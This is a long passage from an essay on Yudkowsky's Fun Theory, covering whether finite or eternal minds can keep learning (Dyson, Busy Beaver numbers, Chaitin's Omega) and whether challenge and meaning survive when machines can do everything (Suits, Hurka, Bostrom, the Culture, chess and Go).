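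A mind that can observe a changing world need not get stuck in a cycle, because different things can happen to it each time it returns to the same state. But it still has no more than 2ᴺ states. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the deliberately silly suggestion that a mind could have endless new experiences by spending a year contemplating the number 1, then a year on 2, and so on. This would require the infinite computing resources the reader assumed, since a person with 300 bits of memory could count only to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

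Another reader pointed out that people can keep learning from a noisy experience however often it is repeated. Each toss of a bent coin, for example, slightly improves the estimate of how often it lands heads. Someone replied that the estimate has to be stored in a finite number of digits. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses as the one before, so the learning slows long before the memory is full.

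A mind that returns to an earlier state can't remember having been there, because the memory would make the state different. So exact repetition can't make it feel bored. If it enjoyed the first cycle, it will enjoy every later one equally. The forgetful botanist was in a similar position, except that she might have worked out what was happening to her.

It is harder to say whether the later cycles are worth anything. One reader, who used the pseudonym Peer, explained that the Peer of Egan's novel thinks an experience has no value if somebody has already had exactly the same one. The reader disagreed, arguing that a pleasure or a pain is just as real the second time. This is hard to deny about pain, since nobody would excuse a torturer just because his victim had suffered in exactly the same way before and forgotten it. A pleasant afternoon should keep its value too. Someone who holds boredom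 as a value can still say that the second cycle adds nothing to what the life contains. An endless life would then be neither better nor worse than one complete cycle.

Some people would not mind repeating experiences. One commenter said that if he ever exhausted Fun Space, he would delete some of his memories and enter a simulation of the twenty-first century, where everything would be exciting again.

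### Thinking for ever in a cooling universe

The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in *Time Without End* (1979) that it seemed "hardly worthwhile to be immortal" if one eventually had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. He wanted to know whether life could continue forever, with an ever-growing memory, in a universe that kept expanding and cooling.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on flesh and blood, so it could move into whatever material suited the cold. He also assumed that a colder mind would think proportionally more slowly. At half the temperature it would think half as fast but use only a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy. If the energy per thought kept falling fast enough, infinitely many thoughts could use a finite total amount of energy, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never adds up to more than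 2.

Thinking produces waste heat, however, and very cold bodies radiate heat slowly, so below a certain temperature a society that thought continuously would produce heat faster than it could radiate it away. Dyson proposed that the society hibernate. It would think for a while, then sleep while its radiators shed the excess heat, and it would sleep for a larger share of the time as the universe aged. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live like this forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours. Its thinking would become so slow that, to double the total number of thoughts it had ever had, it would have to wait until the universe was sixteen times as old.

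Dyson hoped that physics would prove inexhaustible, as Kurt Gödel had shown mathematics to be. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a mechanical procedure can list a consistent set of axioms, and the axioms are rich enough for arithmetic, they leave some mathematical questions unanswered. But an inexhaustible world would be of little use to someone whose memory was full, and a digital memory can't grow beyond what the available atoms can hold. Dyson suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, his descendants could measure the angle to more and more digits.

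Such a memory would grow only as the logarithm of time. It would gain as much capacity while the universe aged from ten billion to a hundred billion years as it would from a hundred billion to a trillion, but on Dyson's schedule the second period would contain nearly twice as much thought. The society would always be learning something permanent, but it would keep an ever smaller share of what it experienced. Dyson accepted that this would severely restrict new knowledge.

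Twenty years later, astronomers had evidence that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that any civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy, whether or not the expansion accelerated. If a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, caused the acceleration, the universe would also have a minimum temperature. A society could not get colder than that without running refrigerators, so Dyson's energy savings would end. Hibernation would also require an alarm clock, and any clock uses power and eventually fails.

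Krauss and Starkman also considered computers that waste almost no energy. These might perform infinitely many computations, but with finite information, only finitely many of them could be different. A thinker with limited memory would also have to erase information, which uses energy. They concluded that any civilization's conscious life must be finite, though it could be extremely long.

People would have less to learn from the sky well before then. Krauss and Starkman calculated that in a little over two trillion years, the expansion of the universe would have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies so much that no one could detect it. Astronomers born after that could not discover by observation the galaxies beyond the supercluster that astronomers can see today.

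Dyson did not concede, and in NASA's *Life in the Universe* he described six months of friendly argument in which each side tried to prove the other wrong. His title asked whether life is digital or analog, because his case for survival may depend on whether thinking has to consist of separate steps. A later article in Scientific American repeated the conclusion that thinking could not go on for ever, this time for a universe with a cosmological constant, because the observable part of it would contain only a finite amount of information. If that is right, nobody will live endlessly, and the supply of new things to learn only has to outlast the energy.

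### The longest-running machines

Physics might rule out an endless supply of insights even if mathematics contained one. To suggest that mathematics does, Yudkowsky used the Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that looks at one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. A table of rules tells it what to write in the cell, which way to move and which state to enter next. Here is a machine with two states:

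| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

If it starts in state A on a tape of zeros, it stops after six steps, leaving four 1s on the tape. Many other two-state machines never stop, but none that stops runs longer than this one. The Busy Beaver number for *n* states, written *S*(*n*), is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a blank tape, so *S*(2) is 6.

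No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could find out whether any machine ever stops by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that will run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all machines. The same test would work with an upper limit on *S*(*n*), so no program can compute one for every *n* either, and *S*(*n*) must eventually outgrow every function a computer can calculate.

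Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that ever larger machines keep showing new and interesting kinds of behaviour. We can make the argument more precise. Suppose all machines fell into finitely many kinds, and for each kind we had a rule for calculating the longest time a machine with *n* states could run before stopping. The largest of these answers would be a computable upper limit on *S*(*n*), which is impossible. So no finite list of such rules can cover every machine, and someone who studied the machines for ever would always meet some that her existing rules didn't cover.

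With infinite time and unlimited tape, she could run all the machines of a given size side by side. She would eventually see the last one to stop, but she would not know it was the last, because others would still be running.

Yudkowsky's figures from 2008 are out of date in two places:

| States | What he reported in 2008 | What we know now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 6, 21 and 107 | The same |
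| 5 | Believed to be 47,176,870 | Proved to be 47,176,870 |
| 6 | At least about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ | More than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 |

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* credits the new bound for six states to a contributor known as mxdys. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of about eight tens. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), mxdys broke the record in June 2025 and again nine days later. Even the bound from 2022 has more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

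*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of them without academic posts, settled the five-state case. They had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines would stop, and they used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof-checking program, in July 2026.

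The proof gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, because it shows that what looks impossible can become merely very hard, as he says. In 1963 Radó called the problem for four states "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady, who solved it twenty years later, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. The proof also shows how rare the surprises are. General methods dealt with all but thirteen of the machines, about one in fourteen million, and those thirteen needed their own proofs. One behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, and another counts in a system based on the Fibonacci numbers.

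Some larger machines encode problems that mathematicians already cared about. Somebody has built a machine with 25 states that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof of the value of *S*(25) would therefore settle it. A machine with 748 states can search for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the value of *S*(748) can't be proved from them. Anyone who wanted to keep learning these numbers would sooner or later need new axioms, and the old ones wouldn't determine which to adopt.

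The case of six states may already be beyond current mathematics. BusyBeaverWiki's list in autumn 2026 still had about 1,300 undecided machines. Deciding whether one of them, Antihydra, ever stops is much like solving the Collatz problem, which is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Probability arguments suggest that Antihydra never stops, but nobody can prove it.

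A new Busy Beaver record does not always require a new idea. A commenter on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* recalled that in 2020 the record for seven states came from a modified version of the six-state champion. In 2022, people searching among six-state machines found one that ran longer than that seven-state machine. This is encouraging for Yudkowsky, because the search found something that building on the old champion had missed.

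### Endless digits that teach nothing

An endless series of truths that don't follow from one another can still be worthless to a learner. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, as the probability that a computer program will eventually stop if coin tosses choose each of its bits. (The programs must be in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another.) Omega's binary digits contain a lot of information. Someone who knew the first thousand could run all possible programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped. Once the total matched the known digits, any program of up to a thousand bits that was still running would never stop, because if it did, the total would exceed Omega.

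The binary digits of Chaitin's constant, Omega, look like coin tosses. Chaitin proved that no program much shorter than *n* bits can print the first *n* of them. Someone who had studied the first thousand would have no better than an even chance of guessing the next. If an oracle revealed one digit every morning, that person would learn a new mathematical truth each day that no summary of the earlier ones covered. But by Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, the gain from each digit would be zero, the same as from watching television static.

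So an irreducible series does not necessarily contain insights. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because Omega and the Busy Beaver numbers contain essentially the same information, and a person with unlimited time could work out either from the other. Yudkowsky did say that the insights should be learnable, but the growth of *S*(*n*) is not evidence that they are.

The machines themselves provide better evidence, because people can inspect their rules and a method that works on one often works on millions of others. To learn from a new machine, a person needs it to be similar enough to earlier ones that she can start analyzing it, but different enough that what she already knows doesn't tell her whether it stops. The argument from *S*(*n*) guarantees that there will always be differences, but nobody has shown that there will always be enough similarity. Beyond some number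 of states, the remaining machines might all be like the digits of Omega, with no explanation shorter than the fact that one stops and another does not. Yudkowsky calls his argument suggestive but not conclusive, which seems fair.

### Whether the deep insights come first

Even if learning never ended, it might get shallower. Yudkowsky imagines someone who has collected every insight as deep as parity, then all the lesser ones, until the only delight left is learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He replies that any list of the deep insights we know about will be finite, so a finite list is no evidence that we have found them all. That is true, but it also gives us no evidence that there are more to find.

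There is some reason to expect deep insights to come early, because they help with many other problems. A learner will probably need an insight that helps with one problem in ten within her first few dozen problems, but she may go a lifetime without needing one that helps with one in a million. The number of widely useful insights is also limited. If no problem draws on more than twenty insights, at most 200 can each help with at least a tenth of all problems, and at most 2,000 with at least a hundredth. A person who learned one of these a year would have them all within two thousand years, and everything she learned afterwards would help with fewer than one problem in a hundred.

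This calculation assumes that she always faces the same mixture of problems, but the mixture changes as she learns. A woman who has invented group theory works on questions she could not have asked before, and an insight that is useless to beginners may help with half of the new ones. Deep ideas can also come late in mathematics. Turing's proof about which programs stop applies to every computer and every programming language, but it came more than two thousand years after Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. But a mind that can't grow can hold only so many questions, so the mixture can't keep changing for ever. Such a mind should expect its insights to get narrower eventually, though perhaps not for millions of years.

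One gloomier commenter predicted that a person would eventually lump every class of problem into one big class called "problems", and find the next problem as dull as another piece of carving. But that is the chess program's mistake of choosing a description so broad that everything fits it.

### Larger puzzles and copied answers

Another commenter could not see how solving one more irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making one more table leg. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He expects readers to object that they would not want to study slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time, and he answers that a lack of novelty is only one problem with Peer's life. A person may learn something from a new machine but not from another table leg, yet studying such machines could still be a poor way to spend a life. The puzzles do absorb some people. About 400 members of the Busy Beaver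 group exchanged some 135,000 messages in a little over three years.

A third reader thought the theory reflected its audience's taste for mathematics, and asked whether a golfer's perfect world would have holes at astronomical distances. A game designer replied that people who hated mathematics at school still enjoy working out how a game behaves, and that mathematics is a convenient way to estimate how many complex systems there are to learn. This answers the complaint about taste but does not show that golf is inexhaustible, and a golfer who wanted endless novelty might have to take up something else.

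The commenter who compared mathematical problems with table legs also worried that people might one day copy insights directly from one brain to another. Then only discoveries that were new to everybody would be left, and there might not be enough natural problems for everyone. Sharing would certainly use up lessons faster. The collection of a hundred million human lessons would last one person nearly two million years. If a hundred million people each learned a different lesson and instantly copied it to everyone else, they would finish the collection in a week.

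Some lessons would be harder to exhaust. People would go on having quarrels, friendships and children, and what a father learns about his own daughter is not in any collection made before she was born. General insights such as parity are easier to exhaust, because only one person has to discover each of them. In a population that shared everything, most people would never discover one. That is already true today, since nearly everyone who understands calculus learned it from somebody else. Many of them enjoyed learning it, but they had to work to understand it, and copying would remove that work too.

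## Challenge when the result can be had without effort

Yudkowsky fears that technology could take the work out of nearly everything people enjoy, not only learning. He illustrates this with a joke about computer games. Suppose machines do all the work, and anyone who gets bored can play games far better than ours. Games have difficult parts, so someone will write programs to help players who get stuck. One programmer will then be making games harder while another makes them easier, and it would be simpler to sell an easy game. An easy game would also give players who want gold and experience points more of them per hour. The process ends with a screen that permanently displays "YOU WIN", and perhaps a robot to look at it.

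If players wanted only points, they would prefer that screen to any other game. One of Yudkowsky's readers strongly objected to the idea that anyone plays for the gold. He played to improve, enjoyed himself most just after beating something that had been too hard for him, and found a game really fun only if he had first failed at it repeatedly. Another reader mentioned Progress Quest, a parody of role-playing games in which all the battles run automatically while the player watches the numbers rise.

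### Goals that are good to pursue

Yudkowsky concludes that some goals can't give a long life its meaning, because people can reach them and then have nothing left to do. He contrasts wanting the world to be in a certain state with wanting a certain process to go on. A woman who wants a clean kitchen has the first kind of goal, and she would be happy if someone else cleaned it. If she loves cooking, she wants to do the cooking herself, and a delivered meal is no substitute. Yudkowsky thinks a long life needs goals that are good to pursue, not just to reach.

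Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals such as curing cancer. A researcher might be on course to find a cure after twenty years of absorbing work, making friends and learning new skills along the way. If an alien offered her the cure today for thirty dollars, he says she should take it. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so at that rate about two hundred million people would die during a twenty-year delay.

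People often want both a result and the work of achieving it. A man restoring an old boat, for example, may want both the boat and the work. If he needs it to rescue people from a flood, he should accept a finished one, but if he wants it for Sunday sailing, he may reasonably refuse. The choice depends on how much harm the delay would do compared with what the work is worth to him. One reader drew from this the awkward conclusion that if a goal were really important, people would get an AI to achieve it while they did something fun, such as baking fruitcakes. People would then keep for themselves only the challenges whose results hardly mattered.

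Another reader doubted that the distinction between states and processes mattered. Memories are physically stored in the brain, so they are part of the state a person ends up in. He couldn't think of an end state, memories included, that was worth less than the whole history leading up to it.

Memories can be false. Suppose two women have the same vivid memory of climbing a mountain, but one climbed it and the other had the memory installed while she slept. Their present states could be identical, yet most climbers would not accept the installed memory as a substitute for the climb. Memories can also disappear. If a woman had eighty good years and forgot them all in her last week, it would be very odd to call those years worthless. Someone who values having really done things must therefore care about history as well as the present state.

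Yudkowsky also wants the effort, the victory and the person to be real. In a race, the other runners must exist, and the result must not be arranged in advance. The runner must use her own skill and willpower rather than press a button marked "Win". She must also be conscious, since a program could run imitation races trillions of times a second with nobody experiencing them. Yudkowsky adds that she didn't design her own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. Readers objected that the designers hadn't designed their own brains. He answered that he had said only "purer", because nobody can make himself from nothing.

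If doing something by one's own strength is a matter of degree, there is no obvious place to draw the line. A climber might use a map, a weather forecast, bottled oxygen or a helicopter. Most people would say the helicopter defeats the purpose and the map does not, but climbers disagree about oxygen. Games deal with this problem by having rules.

### Golf and the grasshopper

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of what such rules are for. Suits (1973) identified four elements of a game, which golf illustrates well:

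- The goal is a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
- The means are the ways of reaching the goal that the game allows, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole.
- The lusory attitude, from the Latin *ludus*, or "game", is the player's acceptance of these rules because they make the activity possible.

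The Marginalian (2026) quotes his shorter version, that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A driver who keeps to the speed limit also accepts a slower way to reach her goal, but she isn't playing a game, because she does it for safety or to avoid a fine. Someone who walks to work because he can't afford the bus isn't playing a game either, but someone who leaves his car at home to see whether he can get there on foot by eight is playing one.

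Suits used this definition to describe utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue based on Aesop's fable of the ants and the grasshopper. In his utopia, machines supply everything people need. A man who loves carpentry can still build a house, but he could have a perfect one at once, so he is choosing a less efficient means for the sake of building it. A scientist who works out for herself answers already stored in the computers is like someone who solves a crossword without looking at the solution. Both are playing games, and Suits concluded that game-playing is what would be left for people to do.

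This claim seems too strong, because people could still talk, listen to music and fall in love without setting themselves any obstacle. It is more plausible if limited to challenges, since a challenge that nobody needs to face is very like a game. Suits also saw that people might not be content with a life of games. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines the inhabitants of utopia deciding that such a life is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved scientific problems still need solving.

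Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who admires Suits, thinks they would be wrong to despair. In the New Statesman (2019), he writes that the fun of games doesn't explain why we admire people who excel at them, or why we take pride in playing well. His explanation is that achieving something difficult is good in itself. The rules of golf and chess make their goals difficult in absolute terms, not just harder than they would otherwise be. Tying your shoelaces with one hand is harder than with two, but it is not much of an achievement.

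In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas debate where the value of games comes from. Hurka thinks a game's difficulty makes it worth playing, and he finds a second good in the player's choosing it for that difficulty. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so all the value lies in getting it there. Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity, and Hurka takes games to be the clearest counterexample. He still thinks that if two activities are equally difficult, one that also produces something good is better. He can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that, as long as there are diseases, curing one is worth more than a round of golf.

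Difficulty alone can't be enough, though. Copying out a telephone directory with a pen held between the teeth would be hard, and the obstacle would be voluntary and unnecessary, but few people would admire someone for doing it. Hurka can reply that difficulty consists mainly in complexity. A chess player has to fit many steps into a plan and revise it as her opponent moves, whereas each line of the directory is much like the last. This brings him close to Yudkowsky's view that people keep learning from a good activity.

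A chosen obstacle is in one sense arbitrary, as critics may say, because it wouldn't matter if golf holes were slightly wider. But people can have good reasons for preferring one set of obstacles to another. In the late fifteenth century, players gave the chess queen her modern powers, and the new version of the game replaced the old one because it was faster and richer. Such reasons don't make the result matter to anyone who isn't interested in the game. Whether that is a defect depends on whether an achievement has to be useful, and people admire athletes and musicians for much that isn't useful.

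John Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka's starting point. He thinks the main good in games is play itself, and that success in a game has value only because playing it is already worthwhile. *Games and the Good Life* argues that either play or success can be the main good. That seems right, since a clumsy cricket match among friends can be well worth playing even if nobody achieves anything, and a champion may be justly proud of a victory that years of preparation had made rather joyless.

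One of Yudkowsky's readers found another limitation of games. Tired of the repetitive tasks in an online game, he wrote programs to do them for him. He then realised that an extraordinarily efficient method is an invention in the real world but counts as cheating in a game, where the developers will probably remove it. A world that offered only games like this would discourage one of the best human responses to a difficult problem. Chess is better in this respect, because nobody changes the rules when a player finds a stronger opening.

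The philosopher Christopher Yorke has also asked what games could be good enough for Suits's utopia. He argues that people would tire of games like ours over an endless life, but that we couldn't know whether very different games were worth hoping for. The first half of this dilemma depends on Williams's claim that interests run out, which may not be true of everybody. The second half would apply equally to symphony orchestras, which a medieval peasant could not have pictured but which were still worth having for his descendants.

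### When nothing needs doing

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a world "post-instrumental" if human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines have taken over all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which they can do everything else better too. Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by learning to live well at leisure, with hobbies, sports, art and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder because it also removes many of the reasons for hobbies. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept, or to study if an AI could edit the knowledge into their brains.

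In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, because necessities like paying the rent and brushing our teeth give our lives a shape. He asks whether we would turn into contented blobs without them. The Independent reports that he has "five rings of defence" against futility. Two of these, pleasure and rich experience, such as the appreciation of beauty, need no challenge. Challenge is involved in two others, activities that people value for their own sake and what Bostrom calls artificial purpose.

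A person creates an artificial purpose by giving herself a goal that limits how she may reach it. A machine could put her at the top of Mount Everest, but if her goal is to climb the mountain on foot, she has to do the climbing herself. This is Suits's idea again, and Bostrom also uses golf as his example.

Some people will feel that such purposes are fake, so Bostrom looks for natural ones that people don't have to make up for themselves. Suppose Ada cares about Ben, and Ben wants Ada to learn the violin. A machine could play better than she ever will, but that would not give Ben what he wants, so Ada has a real purpose that only she can fulfil. Bostrom admits that this is a bit hokey. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* has a version that sounds worse, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. If Ben takes up his wish only to keep Ada busy, she might reasonably tell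 him to drop it.

Bostrom's more ordinary examples are stronger because the wishes in them already exist. A community can't keep up a tradition by building robots to perform its rituals. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him, suggested the example of a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had asked an AI to write it, even if it was very good. Alexander adds that a hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, which no machine can do for them.

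People can't hand over every important goal, because in cases like these their own effort is part of the result. But such goals may not be very challenging. A father will probably love his daughter's drawing even if it was easy to make, and a wedding speech takes only a few evenings. Natural purposes therefore have results that matter, but they often lack the difficulty of games, whose results don't matter much. The most promising activities combine difficulty with results that matter, as when a team plays in a tournament that its town has cared about for generations.

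Bostrom suspects that there are also many quieter reasons for doing things, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars that we can't see by day, because urgent needs outshine them. If he is right, people today are poor judges of how much would still matter without those needs. But we can't yet tell how many such reasons there are, and some people may care about few of them.

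Hammerton is not convinced that this makes for a good life. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, but he does not explain how to weigh one against the other. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom replies that virtuously loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and he develops his own theory that allows this. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend this theory against its rivals, and so shows only that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia.

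Both criticisms are fair, but natural purposes weaken the problem that Metz's theory raises. Ada's playing makes Ben happy in a way that nothing else could, so her effort produces something of value even though it is redundant for practical purposes. It is harder to say whether such contributions are large enough to make a whole life meaningful, though many people today contribute mainly to the lives of a few friends and relatives.

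Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genetics and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in a year's time. The champions would be people with the best genes who never missed a training session. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest would win. This is a serious problem for top-level competition, which is much less exciting when everyone knows the result. It matters less to an amateur who wants to lift her own weight, and she can choose not to look at the forecast.

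### The shortcut that is always there

Yudkowsky doubts that declining is always so easy. In *Harmful Options* (2008), he asks readers to imagine a game in which every level has a side corridor that bypasses all the enemies and provides all the same rewards. A player can ignore the corridor, but she can always see it out of the corner of her eye. Yudkowsky thinks the game would be less fun even if she never took it.

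An ideally rational agent could never be worse off for having an extra option, because it could ignore the option without effort. Real agents must spend effort considering their choices. Yudkowsky points out that you could write an unbeatable chess program in one line if the winning move were always the only legal one. He also cites findings that people are less happy choosing one dessert from fourteen than from two, and that resisting a biscuit leaves them worse at later mental tasks. Neither finding has held up well. One of his readers soon pointed to research that found no significant effect of extra choice on satisfaction, and in 2016 a replication by 23 laboratories found almost no sign that using willpower depletes it.

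The corridor example doesn't depend on those experiments, and readers supplied real cases. In *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, players can get around almost every obstacle by crawling through ventilation shafts. One reader thought this undermined the rest of the game, even though players don't have to use the shafts. Another played *Skyrim* on a high difficulty setting and was tempted to lower it after every hard battle, but he still found the harder setting more satisfying.

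The difference may lie in whether using the shortcut counts as playing. The shafts are part of *Deus Ex*, so a player who avoids them is deliberately playing badly by the game's own standards. Carrying the ball to the hole doesn't count as playing golf, and golfers aren't bothered that they could do it. Chess players enjoy games while carrying phones that could beat either of them. A shared rule seems to protect a challenge better than private resolve does, because nobody has to decide at every move whether to take the shortcut. So a world full of shortcuts need not spoil every challenge, provided that people can agree on rules.

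Rules can't easily protect a challenge whose point is real danger. If a climber knows that machines will rescue her whenever she calls, she is not risking her life. Bostrom's book briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and no rescue will come, which is Alexander's favourite idea in the book. But a climber dying in a crevasse there might shout that she had changed her mind. If the machines saved her, the zone would not be free of rescue after all, and if they didn't, they would let her die because of an earlier wish.

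Mountaineering today suggests a compromise. Rescue is possible on many mountains, though it may come late or not at all, and climbers don't think the possibility of rescue makes their climbs fake. A zone with slow and uncertain rescue might be dangerous enough for most people. Someone would still have to decide who could enter. Yudkowsky thinks adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who have not chosen to trust them, so the best rule would probably let people limit their own options in advance.

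### Minor characters

Even people who refuse shortcuts can't opt out of living in a world with far superior minds. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses the Culture, an interstellar society in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have almost anything they ask for. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. According to Banks, the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, so it sends agents to help less advanced civilisations.

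Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this work better and faster alone. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are supposed to be the heroes, but Aslan defeats the White Witch, and he could have led the armies without them. The Minds likewise take over as the main characters. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds above them. If they would, the Minds are a drawback that people accept in exchange for the good things in the Culture.

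He also thinks it unwise for a society to justify itself by rescuing others, because it will eventually run out of people to rescue. Either its own way of life is already worth living, or it needs to change.

Several readers defended the Culture. One argued that people need the Minds, who protect them from anyone ambitious enough to seize power. Another appealed to the economic principle of comparative advantage, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, whereas the person gives up only one, so people should make widgets. But someone pointed out that this works only if the number of Minds is fixed. If the matter and energy that support a person could support another Mind instead, that Mind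 would produce far more. Even if both sides gained from trade, few people would feel needed for making one widget a year.

*31 Laws of Fun* contrasts the bands of about fifty in which our ancestors lived with today's world of billions, where hardly anyone can be the best at anything already. But a village doctor need not feel useless just because there are better doctors in the capital, since her patients would go untreated without her. She would feel useless if one of those doctors moved in next door and treated everyone for free. So the harm comes less from superior minds existing than from their being ready to do whatever a person was about to do.

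This fits Yudkowsky's remedy, which is to keep superintelligences off the local playing field or to change people's emotions so that they don't mind being overshadowed. He prefers the first for people who are already alive. He also wants them to grow more intelligent over time, until they become something like Minds. A reader objected that among six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow the rest. It would be odd to hold that person back because others weren't ready. Yudkowsky's essay gives no clear answer, and any answer would have to restrict either her growth or what she could do for her neighbours.

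### How difficult a challenge should be

If people could choose any level of difficulty, psychology might help them choose well. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called complete absorption in an activity "flow." He thought it was most likely when a task had clear goals, gave immediate feedback and stretched a person's skills without overwhelming them. He and Judith LeFevre (1989) had 78 working adults carry pagers for a week and report what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pagers went off. The participants were in flow much more often at work than in their free time, but they were also more likely to wish they were doing something else when they were at work.

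This is mildly discouraging for a world of leisure, because people may not choose the challenges that would absorb them. But the study counted people as being in flow whenever they rated both the challenge and their skill above their own averages, so it can't show that balancing the two produces absorption. In 2015 Carlton Fong and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that this balance was moderately related to flow, and that clear goals and a sense of control were also important. Being in flow also doesn't show that an activity is worthwhile, since Peer seems to be in flow whenever he carves a table leg.

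Research on learning gives a more exact answer. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, Robert Wilson and colleagues (2019) calculated that some simple learners improve fastest when they get about 15 per cent of their answers wrong. For example, a learner might have to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Her impression is the true signal, of strength *d*, plus random noise, and she makes a mistake when the noise outweighs the signal. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, her error rate is Φ(−*d*/*σ*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

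The learner improves by reducing the noise. When the signal is very strong, she is already nearly always right, so she has little to gain. When it is very weak, she is almost guessing, and slightly less noise hardly helps. She benefits most when the signal is as strong as the noise, which gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 15.9 per cent.

| Signal compared with noise | Error rate | Benefit of slightly less noise (best = 100) |
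|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 73 |
| 1 | 16% | 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 45 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5 |

The result applies to learners that choose between two answers and improve by small steps that reduce their errors. Wilson and colleagues tested it on simple artificial neural networks and on a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. Even for these learners, the best error rate depends on the noise. It is about 18 per cent with a Laplace distribution, which produces large deviations more often, and 25 per cent with a Cauchy distribution, which produces enormous ones.

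So a good challenge need not follow the rule. The rule applies to learning that works by reducing noise, but a beginner with her first Rubik's Cube may fail every time for weeks and then understand something all at once. The rule is also about speed of learning, not enjoyment. Players on a chess site that matches them with equals lose about as often as they win, and they keep coming back. The calculation still supports Yudkowsky's general point, since a learner who never fails has almost nothing to gain.

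### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess offers some evidence of what happens to a challenge once machines are better at it. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and ordinary phones now run programs that would beat any human player. People still play chess. In December 2022 Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members, though that counts accounts, not regular players, and the pandemic and a popular television series had both helped it grow.

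In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and played previously unseen moves more often. These new moves also tended to be better than new moves had been before.

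This is good evidence that superior machines need not make human play stale. However, players study with the programs and may have memorised some of the new moves from them, in which case those moves were new only to the record of human games. The study also measured the quality of play, not whether the players still found it worthwhile. Lee retired in 2019, and one reason he gave was that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

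Chess and Go may also be unusually easy cases. Tournaments ban help from computers, which keeps machines out of the competition, as Yudkowsky recommends. Winning these games never served a practical purpose, so machines did not take away a useful job when they overtook human players. Most players had also accepted long before then that they would never be the best.

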